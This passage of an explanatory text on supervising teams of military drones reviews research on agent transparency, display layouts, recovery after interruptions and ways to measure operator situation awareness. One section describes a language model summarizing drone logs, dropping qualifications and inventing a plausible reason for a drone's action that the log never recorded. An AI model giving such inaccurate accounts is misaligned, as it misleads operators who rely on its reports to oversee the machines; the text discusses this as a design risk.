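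- Why? The vehicle has a long covered load, and the planning software ranks launchers above road coverage.
- How sure is it? The classifier gives 85%, based on one camera.
- What will it do next? It will follow the truck off the main road, leaving two stretches unwatched.

Transparency is the extent to which a display lets the operator answer such questions. Engineers also use the word in nearly the opposite sense, calling a remote-controlled arm transparent if its user forgets that it is there. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, distinguish "seeing through" automation, as with the arm, from "seeing into" it. A supervisor needs to see into the automation because it is one of the things to watch.

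### Three levels of transparency

The most widely used scheme for deciding what to show is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which the US Army researcher Jessie Chen and others proposed in 2014. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen et al., 2018) describes its three levels, which follow Endsley's three levels of awareness. Level 1 covers the machine's current state, goals and plans. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely its plan is to succeed, and how uncertain those predictions are.

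Level 2 matters most when the operator knows something that the software doesn't. For example, the planner might send drone 4 on a longer route to avoid a no-fly zone that a commander lifted an hour ago. If the display shows only the route, the operator may find it odd but leave it unchanged. If the display also lists the zone as a constraint, the operator can tell the planner to ignore it.

Endsley's levels build on one another, but a display can offer any of the SAT levels without the others. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department, notes a suggestion from the 2014 work that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and its predicted result. Nobody had tested this at the time of the review. On the road watch, "drone 4 leaving, two stretches unwatched for ten minutes" may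 be enough to decide whether to call the drone back, but it gives the operator no way to discover that the supposed launcher is a truck.

The model is less helpful with the second of the five questions. One display built on it puts the machine's perceptions of its surroundings at level 1, alongside its location and remaining resources. But drone 4's position is probably right and its launcher label is wrong, so presenting both in the same way encourages the operator to trust them equally.

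### The experiment with two plans

The best-known test with several vehicles is by Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*. College students played the operator of a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, software recommended plan A and offered plan B as its second choice. The students did eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, plan A was wrong because the software lacked information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. Messages before each mission gave the students a chance to notice the problem.

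At the lowest level, operators saw only the plan. The next level added the reasons for it, such as speed and sensor coverage, in a text box and a wheel whose wedges showed how much each factor counted. The highest level also showed uncertainty, by making wedges and vehicle icons see-through and adding statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed" to the text.

The first two columns of results below follow Bhaskara's account, though the figures for the plan alone are calculated from the differences she gives. The last column combines the first two for five right plans and three wrong ones.

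| Display | Accepted plan A when it was right | Rejected plan A when it was wrong | Correct choices overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

When students saw only the plan, they did only slightly better than the 62.5% they would have scored by always accepting plan A. Showing them the reasons for the plan helped both when plan A was right and when it was wrong. Showing uncertainty helped almost entirely with rejecting wrong plans, which is the harder task for a supervisor. Neither workload nor response time rose as the display showed more information.

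The experiment offers designers limited guidance because the information behind the software's recommendations was always accurate, and the software erred only because it lacked other information. In contrast, Drone 4's explanation ("long covered load, matches launcher") contains the error itself. Clearly explaining a recommendation based on false premises may make the operator more confident in the wrong plan.

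The other is that the software was wrong so often. Suppose a planner makes one bad proposal in 200, and the operator accepts and rejects proposals at the rates in the bottom row. The operator would have an 81% chance of stopping the bad one, but would also reject about 22 of the 199 good ones. Real operators would probably adjust by accepting nearly everything, which would lower their chance of stopping the bad one.

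### Repetitions and reviews

*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) reports a follow-up to the two-plan experiment. The follow-up separated predictions from uncertainty and had the software state how it had dealt with each unknown, for example by assuming that a search would end quickly. Participants again performed best when they saw everything, without a rise in workload, but this time they took longer to decide. According to an early report that Bhaskara cites, they also rated the fullest display the least usable.

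A third experiment used a simulated robotic mule, a small ground vehicle that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Participants watched a virtual scene for threats while tracking the mule through a display of icons. They understood the reasons for its behavior and predicted its future state slightly better when the display showed the mule's predictions as well as the reason for its current behavior. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further improvement. Workload stayed level throughout.

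In a systematic literature search, Van de Merwe and colleagues narrowed 1,575 papers to 17 experiments, just over half of them military. Transparency generally helped people both respond to a machine's proposals and supervise it, without adding to their workload. The results varied with the task, the kind of machine and how well designers had integrated the extra information into the main display.

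Most of the multi-vehicle evidence comes from students, so a later experiment with professionals is useful. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 34 ships' navigators interpreted the output of a system that avoids collisions and groundings by itself. The dissertation that includes this work, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected awareness and task performance but not workload. Unlike a navigator, who follows one ship's decisions, a drone supervisor may receive explanations from several vehicles at once.

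### When an explanation gets in the way

Adding a little more detail to an explanation can undo its benefit. In two experiments that Chen and colleagues review, participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles with an assistant called RoboLeader, which sometimes recommended changing route. One version gave no reason, another gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third gave both the reason and the age of the report, such as one hour.

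In the first experiment, people who saw the reason chose better routes and accepted fewer bad recommendations than people who saw none. Those who also saw the age of the information did about as badly as those who saw no reason, and they trusted the assistant more. This was probably because the age was hard to use. Fog reported an hour ago may have cleared or thickened, and people can't tell which from the age alone. In the second experiment, where people had information about both routes, showing the reason no longer helped overall, and the display's effect depended on how prone each person was to complacency.

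Several explanations at once cause a different problem. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, showed people 90-second recordings of search missions with up to four drones. A drone might report mist and fly lower and slower, or report a person and start tracking them. Seventy-eight online workers each watched one recording, and seven people with drone experience watched all five.

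When only one drone acted and it acted correctly, everyone understood what it had done and why. When two drones acted at about the same time, 64% of the online workers understood both events if the display showed a short notice beside each drone, but only 48% did if it showed full explanations with altitude and speed. Each recording had about 16 viewers, so the difference is two or three people, which is weak evidence by itself. The viewers' comments support the result. They complained most often that things happened too fast, and only about 20% reported looking at both drones' video when both had something to check.

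In one recording from the same study, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to follow it. Five of the seven experienced viewers accepted that a person was there. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse. They may be right, but every version of the display explained the drones' actions, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the drone's behaviour.

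Their remedy for overload was to show the full explanation only when the drone's confidence was low. This saves space, but it hides the evidence when the classifier is confident but wrong. It would be safer to base the amount of explanation on the consequences of the drone's action. A few words are enough when a drone slows down for mist, whatever its confidence, but a drone that leaves its post to follow a supposed launcher should show the still image that led it to do so.

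### What people do with a confidence figure

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested whether operators make better use of software's advice when they can see how it was calculated and how confident the software is. In the experiment, 131 students each completed 200 missions, choosing between two uncrewed vehicles in each. Software recommended one and was right 75% of the time. Every student used both a sparse display and a fuller one that showed how the software had calculated its advice and what outcome it predicted. About half also saw whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation.

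The fuller display made choices faster and more accurate, and lowered workload. The confidence rating had no overall effect on any outcome, although students clearly used it. When the rating was low, they rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, so the gains and losses cancelled out.

The paper also discusses a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots making icing decisions behaved similarly. A display of the system's changing confidence made them less prone to automation bias, but many always disagreed with the system when its confidence was low. If 60 of a classifier's 100 least confident labels are correct, an operator who rejects all 100 will reject those 60 along with the 40 wrong ones.

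When confidence is low, the operator should therefore check the evidence rather than assume the opposite answer. The researchers expected low confidence to make students study the explanation more closely and so benefit more from the fuller display, but the results showed no such interaction. A designer who wants operators to take a second look probably has to build that step into the display, for instance by having it open drone 2's side view whenever drone 4 reports low confidence in an important label.

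The other evidence on confidence is mixed. In one series of experiments, people judged whether blue or orange dots were more numerous, and seeing an aid's certainty didn't help them, whether it was shown as a rating, odds or a percentage. Helldin and colleagues found in 2014 that showing sensor accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets with an automated classifier, but made their decisions slower and gave them more work. Of these tasks, theirs is closest to labelling trucks. Their finding suggests that information about *why* a label is doubtful may be more useful than a bare percentage, though the operator needs time to use it.

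Explanations can also make operators too ready to accept the software's advice. Two earlier studies with the same kind of vehicle task found that transparency made people more inclined to agree with the software, and that they performed better overall mainly because they accepted more of its good advice. In a third study, from 2021, transparency made people less likely to reject wrong advice. Comparisons of displays should report the rates of accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice separately, as in the table above, because overall accuracy can rise while the operator gets worse at catching errors.

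### Panels, groups and disagreements

All these displays concern one decision at a time. With twelve drones, a designer also has to choose how to lay out the team.

One panel per vehicle is the simplest arrangement, and it works well for checking a particular drone's health. Porat and colleagues found that putting all the panels on one screen can cut checking time sharply. But the panels show little about where the drones are in relation to one another or to the ground. In Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's recordings, viewers had to match a coloured drone on the map with its panel on the right, and one viewer complained of missing things while looking between them. Rated workload was highest in the recordings that required viewers to check both the map and the panels.

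Placing each drone's status beside its symbol saves the operator from looking back and forth between the map and a side panel, but it crowds the map. Patel (2020), in *Improving Human Performance in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction*, compared these layouts for small teams of robots that moved objects together. One display put status and direction on the robots themselves, and another put them in side panels with a text log. A sensible division is to show the current action on the map ("following vehicle 12") and leave battery levels and radio strength in the panels until they need attention.

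Summarizing six drones in one line can give the operator less to read, but the summary has to preserve exceptions. If five drones report an average label confidence of 97% and the sixth reports 85%, the group's average is 95%, and nothing looks wrong. "Five on station, drone 4 following a possible launcher" is hardly longer than the average and shows the operator where to look. The most useful figures for a group are usually the worst value and the number of members that have departed from the plan.

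A disagreement view lists only the objects on which the drones' world models differ. For the truck, it would show drone 2's label, "pipes", beside drone 4's label, "launcher", instead of a combined percentage that hides the conflict. The list could be short enough to read in full. Suppose the drones see 2,000 vehicles in a shift, including 300 that two drones see from different sides. If each classifier independently mislabels one vehicle in 200, the list would contain about three vehicles, all worth checking.

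A list of disagreements between drones would leave out the other 1,700 vehicles, which only one drone saw and whose labels would include eight or nine errors. It would also miss errors that two drones share. An empty list therefore means only that the drones agree about the vehicles that several of them have seen. The display should show the number of those vehicles, since an operator could otherwise read "no disagreements" as "no errors". The planner can make the list more useful by sending a second drone past any vehicle whose label could lead to an attack.

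### Immersive maps

Three-dimensional maps are meant to put everything in one place. The FleetScape headset shows a miniature city with the drones, their routes and the areas they have inspected, alongside a flat map and a text board of alerts. Xu and colleagues tested six pilots with 5, 10 and 15 drones in inspections that lasted seven minutes each. They scored the pilots' awareness from their answers to questions during pauses in the simulation.

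| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of the drones' condition (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

The pilots kept a fair idea of how the mission was going but lost track of individual drones, mostly as the number rose from five to ten. Their grasp of the mission also became shallower. With more drones, they got better at naming the buildings where drones were at work but worse at saying how many had finished surfaces. The drop in the last row may have less to do with the pilots, because fifteen drones covered about 480 of the 532 points and some were probably running out of work.

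The study had no comparison display, so it can't show that the third dimension helped. The same is true of the virtual-reality interface at Fort Campbell. The pilots in the study used the miniature city as their main view, the board for alerts, and the flat map when they lost their bearings. Two suggested grouping the drones, for example by building, and one of them also wanted to colour-code the groups. Pilots had trouble selecting moving drones in crowded areas and had to find them on the board instead.

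When a pilot selected a drone in the first prototypes, the map centred on it, rotated, zoomed in and followed it. This sped up control of that drone, but the pilots said it disrupted their awareness of everything else. In the final version, the map instead moves more gently and an indicator marks the drone. On a battlefield, a display that turns the whole map towards one drone's discovery could hide what another drone is flying into.

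### Where operators look

Eye tracking can show, without interrupting the task, whether an operator knows where a drone is. Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, put five professional military helicopter pilots in a cockpit simulator. The pilots assigned 44 tasks to a team that grew from one drone to seven. Eight times, they received a message to look at a particular drone, and cameras recorded how long they took to find it on the map.

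When pilots knew where to look, they looked there almost immediately. When they were less sure, they often looked first at a different drone, frequently one they had just dealt with. When they had lost track altogether, they looked at several objects before finding the right one.

The median time was 0.48 seconds with two drones, 0.80 with three, 0.54 with four and 0.67 with seven. Shillig and colleagues infer that pilots can keep track of far fewer than the five to seven objects they had expected. The data don't support so firm a conclusion, because none of the differences was statistically significant and the time with four drones was close to the time with two. The team also always grew over the session, so the effects of practice and team size can't be separated. Even the largest difference, about a third of a second, is harmless for most purposes.

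Confusing a drone with one handled recently matters more. An operator who has just rerouted drone 5 and now means to recall drone 4 may select drone 5 again. This mistake is easier to make when the two drones look alike on the map, so the interface should repeat the drone's name, task and location before a command with serious consequences takes effect.

### A better label for the truck

The display currently reads "missile launcher, 85%". A more useful label might read:

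*Launcher or truck? Drone 4, front view at 2 km, 40 seconds ago. Drone 2 saw pipes from the side.*

The display names the two leading possibilities so the operator knows what to look for in the video. It omits a percentage because one would suggest a precision that the classifier doesn't have on this road, and the experiments give little reason to expect a benefit from it. If a designer has a probability tested in these conditions, the display can show it when the operator clicks.

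The map needs to show uncertainty about an object's position differently from uncertainty about its identity. Drone 4's error in locating an object lies mostly along the drone's line of sight, so the map can draw a long, narrow patch in that direction. Similarly, the robotic mule's display drew a larger, fainter patch around a hazard's icon when its location was uncertain. If the map also used faintness to show uncertain identity, the operator couldn't tell which kind of uncertainty it meant.

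RoboLeader's reports suggest that showing the age of a sighting as a number isn't enough. The display can show what that age implies. Once no drone can see the truck, the patch marking its possible location should keep stretching along the road in both directions. The operator can then see at a glance that a drone sent to the middle of the patch may not find the truck, without having to work that out from "4 min".

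The source of a label is the detail most likely to change the operator's decision. If a label is marked "Drone 4", the operator can see that it came from one camera, however many units have since repeated it. The operator should be able to open the still image with one touch. When drone 2's view conflicts with drone 4's, the first line should show both, because that is the easiest way for the operator to reach the right answer.

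Forty labels this long would obscure the map, and most vehicles need only a plain symbol. A workable rule is to show a doubt when it could change what the operator does, such as doubt about whether the truck is a launcher.

### Coming back after an interruption

An operator who watches the map continuously can notice changes because something moves. The operator doesn't see that movement if they look away to answer the radio, or if the link drops and the map then redraws all at once. People can miss large changes that happen during such a break, an effect psychologists call change blindness. The updated map looks complete, but nothing on it marks what changed.

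Suppose the link to drones 4, 5 and 6 drops for four minutes. When it returns, drone 4 is two kilometres from its post, the truck is now labelled a launcher, and drone 6 has turned for home. To spot these changes just by looking at the map, the operator would have to remember how it looked before the link dropped. If the map shows 40 objects, each with a position, a label and a direction, the operator would have to remember 120 items.

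An operator who has missed four minutes can replay them at ten times normal speed in 24 seconds. However, the operator still has to spot the changes, with several now happening at once, and the truck drives another 270 metres during the replay. Alternatively, software can list the changes in a written log.

*Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) compared replay with an automatic table of significant changes. People monitored a simulated air picture and returned to it after interruptions. The table helped them recover, but replay helped little, despite its appeal. This makes sense, because people watching a replay still have to spot the changes themselves, which is the task they fail at.

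For a drone team, such a log needs some features that a continuously connected display does not. Messages delayed by an outage arrive together, so each entry should give both the time of the event and the time the report arrived: "14:02, drone 4 relabelled vehicle 12 from truck to launcher; received 14:05". Without the event time, the operator may think that everything happened at 14:05, or that drone 4 left its post before it changed the label. While the link is down, the map should mark the three drones as out of contact and show a growing area where each could be, instead of a fixed symbol at its last reported position.

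The log should also separate what the drones observed from what they decided. The operator may want to check an observation, such as the new label, or reverse a decision, such as drone 4's departure. Listing these above routine battery changes gets the operator to the urgent matter sooner than a chronological list would.

Merging entries saves reading but can remove a warning. If a vehicle's label changed from truck to launcher and back during the break, a log that listed only net changes would omit both changes, although a label that keeps changing is a good reason to look at the video. The log also contains only events that the software registered, so it can't include a truck that no drone recognised or a camera that slowly lost focus.

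Switching between drones is a small interruption that happens hundreds of times in a shift. While the operator handles one drone, the other eleven carry on, and each time the operator returns to a drone, they have to recall its task and find out what has happened. When the operator selects a drone, the display could use the same log to show what has changed since they last opened that drone's panel. This takes up one line of text and fits the pilots' habit of moving between an overview and a single vehicle. Because the operator may open a panel without reading it, important changes should stay on the list until the operator has dealt with them.

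### Summaries and answers from language models

If twelve drones produce 72 log entries an hour, an operator who returns from a half-hour break has 36 to read, which takes three minutes at five seconds each. A language model could summarize them in a paragraph that takes 20 seconds to read, and could answer questions such as "Why did drone 4 leave its post?" Chen and colleagues imagined a chat box for operators in 2018, but thought it would need either extensive training for the operator or robust language ability in the machine, which current models have.

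A summary is shorter because it leaves things out, and the reader can't see what is missing. Suppose a model drops or distorts one entry in 100. A summary of 36 entries would then contain at least one mistake about 30% of the time. At one in 1,000, the figure falls to 3% to 4%, which may be acceptable for battery levels but perhaps not for a label that could lead to an attack.

A particular risk of machine-written summaries is that they drop qualifications. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined nearly 5,000 summaries by ten models. In a direct comparison, the models' summaries were far more likely than human-written ones to state a result more broadly than the original text did. The texts were scientific and newer models have since replaced those tested, so the rates don't carry over to drone logs, but the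 same type of error can easily occur there. A model could shorten "Drone 4, from one front view, labelled vehicle 12 a launcher" to "Drone 4 is following a launcher", which reads well but presents a doubtful label as fact.

If the operator asks why drone 4 left, a model may infer a plausible reason from the log, such as low coverage to the south, when the planning software actually acted on the launcher label. The operator would have no reason to doubt this answer. The model should therefore give the reason that the planner recorded at the time, or report that it has no record. Even an answer that matches the record would repeat the drone's mistake, because the recorded reason is that a launcher was leaving.

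Designers can limit the damage by not having the model write the details that must be exact. Ordinary software can insert labels, times, positions and sensor names directly from the log, and the model can order and connect them. Each sentence can link to the log entries behind it, and urgent alerts can bypass the summary. Links help only if operators follow them, and the behavior of the viewers who seldom opened both drones' videos suggests that many won't when time is short. A summary is therefore best for catching up on routine matters after a break. For the truck, the operator would do better to see the two images side by side.

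## Testing whether the operator still knows what is going on

Two images side by side help only if the operator looks at them and understands them. A log can record that both were on the screen, but finding out how the operator interpreted them requires testing the operator.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026) draws together 14 systematic reviews and counts 38 tools for measuring situation awareness. Some use questions with checkable answers, some use ratings by the person being assessed or by an observer, and some record signals from the body.

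### Why acceptable workload is not enough

Workload is easier to measure than awareness, and the OFFSET study reported it instead.

Operators can lower their workload by paying less attention to the vehicles. Suppose two operators each receive 40 labels an hour that should each get a 40-second check. One checks them all, which takes about 27 minutes, and the other accepts them all without checking. The second operator is under less strain but knows less about the vehicles. High workload is therefore a useful warning, but normal workload rules out only overload, which is just one of the reasons an operator might have lost track.

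Mission results are not a good substitute either. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance. An operator who has lost track of drone 4 may still complete the mission because the truck happened to stay on the main road.

### Freezing the simulation

The best-supported method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed. The simulation stops at a moment the operator can't predict, and the screens go blank. The operator answers questions from memory, and the simulation resumes. Scorers compare the answers with the simulator's record or, where a question calls for judgement, with the answers of experts who had all the information.

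On the road watch, the questions might be:

- What is the vehicle nearest the bridge? (perception)
- Which stretches of road are unwatched? (comprehension)
- Which drone will have to turn back first? (projection)

The questions have to come from an analysis of the job and cover more than an operator can prepare for. If every freeze includes a question about batteries, operators will memorise battery levels. Scorers should also report each question or level separately, because a single total can hide a weakness in one of them.

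*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) found that in 85.5% of 152 studies, SAGAT detected the difference in awareness that theory predicted. The figure was 94% among the 64 studies that used the method as intended, with real freezes, enough participants and separate analysis by question or level.

These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Endsley was evaluating her own technique, and studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. The calculation also assumes that the theory was right each time, so if a new display made no difference to awareness, a measure that correctly showed this would count as a failure.

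A common objection to SAGAT is that it tests memory. An operator with twelve drones may sensibly look up battery levels when needed instead of remembering them. Endsley found no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory, which answers part of the objection. Researchers can address the rest by choosing questions about things the operator must have in mind to notice a problem, such as which drone has left its post.

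Freezing the task seems to disrupt it little, since none of the 11 studies that tested for an effect on performance or workload found one. But nobody can freeze a real mission, so the method is mostly suited to simulators.

### Asking during the task

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the displays stay on and the task keeps running. The operator gets a signal that a question is waiting, accepts it when ready, and answers. Scorers record whether the answer was right and how long it took. Response time matters because someone who knows the answer, or knows where to find it, should reply faster than someone who has to search. The method suits supervisors because they work with a display in front of them and don't need to memorise everything on it.

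In Endsley's review, however, SPAM detected the expected difference in only 64% of studies. Its scores also correlated with workload, so a slow answer may come from an operator who knows what is happening but is busy. Operators can postpone a question until the situation calms down, so the method tends to sample their awareness at its best. Six of the 15 studies that checked found that the questions harmed performance or raised workload.

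Testing whether operators catch machine errors is also difficult because a question about an error can lead them to notice it. For example, "What has drone 4 recorded for the southbound vehicle?" prompts the operator to check a label they may not have looked at for ten minutes. A tester can therefore use each planted error only once.

Questions during the task are still useful in field exercises. A superior officer can ask over the radio what drone 4 is doing, as might happen on a real mission, and an observer can time the reply.

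### Asking operators to rate themselves

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is the most popular self-rating. After a trial, people usually rate ten items in three groups. Demand covers how unstable, complex and variable the situation was. Supply covers how much attention they had to give it. Understanding covers the amount and quality of the information and how familiar the situation felt. The total is

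SART = understanding + supply − demand

Self-rating is cheap, takes a minute or two and interrupts nothing. But an operator who has missed something, such as drone 4's wrong label, doesn't know it and so has no reason to give a low rating. In a 2020 review, Endsley found that most studies showed no significant correlation between SART ratings and scores on questions with checkable answers. She concluded that self-ratings reflect confidence and workload more than awareness. People also tend to rate their awareness higher after doing well, whatever they knew at the time.

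The formula makes this worse because it subtracts demand. If an operator stops checking labels and the job starts to feel simpler, each of the three demand ratings might fall by two points. The total would then rise by six, even though the operator has learned nothing new.

In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (October 2026), Wang, Xing and colleagues had 18 students and research staff monitor a simulated car or a simulated drone. In each trial, up to three other vehicles approached it, from any of eight directions for the car and 14 positions at three heights for the drone. Participants used camera views, a vest that vibrated to indicate where the threats were, or both. They filled in SART and a workload questionnaire after every trial.

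Wang and colleagues report lower awareness when people monitored the drone. The table averages their results over the three displays and shows how each part of SART contributed to the drop.

| Part of the score | Car, average item rating | Drone, average item rating | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding (3 items) | 5.4 | 4.8 | −1.8 |
| Supply (4 items) | 4.6 | 5.3 | +2.6 |
| Demand (3 items, subtracted) | 3.7 | 5.2 | −4.6 |
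| **Total score** | **23.5** | **19.7** | **−3.8** |

Demand rose by more than the total score fell. People found the drone harder to monitor, as the workload questionnaire also showed, and the formula counts higher demand as lower awareness. Self-rated understanding fell by only 0.6 on a ten-point scale. Wang and colleagues recommend analysing the parts separately for this kind of reason, and they acknowledge that what SART measures is closer to confidence than to accurate knowledge.

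Their result for the vest is harder to interpret. With the screens off and only the vibrations to guide them, participants scored higher than they did with only the cameras (23.7 against 21.3 for the car, and 21.5 against 16.0 for the drone). Wang and colleagues conclude that the vest alone is enough for hazard awareness. They may be right, since the vest directly indicated the direction of each threat, and the task mostly required knowing direction. But people who can see nothing may also feel sure of themselves because there is little to confuse them.

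After each trial, participants reported how many vehicles had approached, from where and in what order. Their answers could show whether they had kept track of what was going on, but the paper doesn't report how often they were right. Because participants monitored one vehicle at a time, the study doesn't show how well anyone can follow a mixed team, though it is a reason to try a vest alongside a drone team's display.

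Self-ratings are more useful alongside SAGAT scores because the two together show which operators answer wrongly but rate their own awareness highly. A test team should want to identify these operators because they won't ask for help, while those who answer wrongly and rate themselves low probably will.

### Eye tracking and other signals

Eye trackers, heart monitors and scalp electrodes record continuously without requiring the operator to answer questions, but it is less clear whether their signals indicate awareness. *Physiological Measurements of Situation Awareness*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, compared such signals with direct measures. Ten of the eye-tracking studies it reviewed also used SAGAT or a variant, and four of them found a significant correlation between those scores and at least one eye measure.

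A correlation with at least one eye measure is weak evidence, because a study that tries ten unrelated measures and accepts a 5% risk of a false positive on each has a 40% chance of finding a correlation by luck. Brain activity is more promising because it agreed with direct questioning in all three studies that measured it, but three studies are few. Heart and eye signals also respond to workload and stress, and changing light makes eye tracking less reliable outside the laboratory.

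Eye tracking is better at showing what an operator can't know than what they do know. An operator who looks at the truck for five seconds may or may not have recognised the pipes. But an operator who neither opened drone 2's video nor looked at its label can't know that the load was pipes unless someone told them. A test team can therefore use gaze records to explain wrong answers, by separating errors the operator never looked at from those they looked at and accepted.

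### The dispute over the concept

These measures may agree only weakly because situational awareness is not one thing, which would be a problem for anyone running such tests. In 2004 the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel called it a folk model, a common-sense label that seems to explain behaviour but only renames it.

Suppose drone 4 follows the truck, two stretches of road go unwatched, and reviewers conclude that the operator "lost situational awareness". If their evidence is that the operator didn't call the drone back, they are supporting the explanation with the event it was supposed to explain, and no fact could prove it wrong. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to break such labels down into specific, measurable things.

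Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended the concept of situational awareness in 2008, along with workload and trust in automation. They argued that a large body of experiments supports all three, and that they can vary separately and call for different remedies. An overloaded operator may need fewer tasks, while one who has time to spare but misunderstands the situation needs better information. They also pointed out that awareness, unlike a choice between actions, can be checked against the facts. For example, a tester can compare where the operator believes drone 4 is with its actual position.

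The critics are right about many accident reports, where investigators apply the label after the outcome is known and nobody questioned the operator at the time. Their argument has less force against a SAGAT test, because testers choose the questions beforehand and an operator can answer correctly and still fail the mission, or answer wrongly and succeed. A tester can satisfy both sides by reporting specific errors, such as "missed six of 20 wrong labels, five of them on vehicles seen only from the front." Unlike a score such as "Awareness: 70%", that result helps a designer decide what to fix, and it holds whether or not awareness is a single thing.

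A third group, including Neville Stanton and Paul Salmon, treats awareness as a property of the whole system of people and machines. This helps trace where information is, but it can make a drone team look better informed than it is. Drone 2's record of the pipes is in the system all along, but the operator may still act as if the truck were a launcher.

### Testing the operator against planted errors

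An ordinary SAGAT test compares the operator's picture with ground truth. A supervisor of autonomous vehicles can also be wrong about the machines, so the test needs a second set of answers to score against. A simulator can provide both, since it has the true scenario and each drone's world model on file. The test could run as follows:

1. The testers plant errors in the drones' world models, such as a wrong label, a stale track, a duplicate or a missing vehicle. Some affect one drone and others affect several.
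2. The drones plan and act on these errors as they would on real ones.
3. The simulation freezes at an unpredictable moment and the screens go blank.
4. For each of several places, some with planted errors and some without, the testers ask what is there and what a particular drone has recorded there.
5. Scorers compare the first answer with ground truth and the second with the drone's record at the moment of the freeze.

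These errors belong in the world model, unlike failures seeded during a live watch, because the test partly measures whether the operator notices what the drones do as a result.

Suppose one freeze on the road watch gives these answers.

| Place | Ground truth | Drone's record | "What is there?" | "What has the drone recorded?" | Planted error caught? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southbound lane | Truck with pipes | Drone 4: launcher | Truck (right) | Truck (wrong) | No |
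| Junction | Bus | Drone 2: bus | Bus (right) | Bus (right) | None planted |
| Behind the bus | Fuel tanker | Drone 5: truck | Truck (wrong) | Truck (right) | No |
| Lay-by | Empty, the car has left | Drone 6: parked car | Empty (right) | Parked car (right) | Yes |

The operator scores 75% on questions about the battlefield and 75% on questions about the machines, but catches only one of the three planted errors, because catching an error requires both answers to be right. In the southbound lane, the operator recognises the truck but doesn't know that drone 4 is about to chase it. Behind the bus, the operator has adopted drone 5's mistake.

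An operator can score high on either measure without catching any of the drones' errors. In a test with 20 places and five planted labeling errors, an operator who just repeats the drones' labels gets 100% on questions about the machines and 75% on questions about the battlefield. The scores are reversed for an operator who watches the video and assumes that the labels match it.

Scorers should also count how often the operator reports an error in a correct record, because an operator who suspects every label would catch all the planted errors but waste time on correct records. They should separate errors that some camera view could have revealed from those that no view could. It would be unfair to mark the operator down for missing a decoy that looks like a launcher from every side, because such a decoy tests the system rather than the operator.

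Varying the delay between planting a wrong label and freezing the simulation shows roughly how long such errors go unnoticed. For example, operators might have caught 30% of wrong labels after one minute and 60% after five. Estimates of how many vehicles one person can supervise have lacked a figure for this delay in noticing errors.

### What twenty planted errors can prove

Suppose an operator catches all 20 errors in a test. It is tempting to conclude that the operator hardly ever misses one. If the true miss rate is p and each error is an independent trial, the chance of no misses in n errors is

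(1 − p)ⁿ

An operator who misses 10% of errors would therefore get through 20 without a miss about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). By convention, a test rules out a miss rate if a result this good would occur less than 5% of the time at that rate. The highest rate that a perfect result leaves open is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Planted errors, all caught | Highest miss rate still possible at 95% confidence |
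|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

An operator who misses 14% of wrong labels would overlook one or two in a shift with ten. If the operator misses one of the 20 in the test, the upper limit on the miss rate rises to about 22%.

Larger tests take many hours of simulation. At four planted errors an hour, 59 errors take about 15 hours and 299 take about 75. Planting errors more often shortens the test, but frequent failures keep operators checking, so the measured miss rate will probably be lower than the one in the field.

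Testers can spread the work over several people, but the results are then not independent, because some operators are better than others. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors each person faces and ρ is how similar one person's results are to each other. If ten operators each face ten errors and ρ is 0.2, the 100 trials count as about 36 independent ones. Even if the operators caught every error, the test could not rule out a miss rate of 8%, compared with 3% if all 100 trials were independent.

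The result also applies only to the kinds of error and the conditions tested. A test with twenty mislabelled trucks in clear weather doesn't show whether the operator would notice stale tracks, or mislabelled trucks under cloud. If a test can include only a few errors, they should probably be ones that could lead to an attack, in the conditions where the classifier is weakest.

### What official rules require

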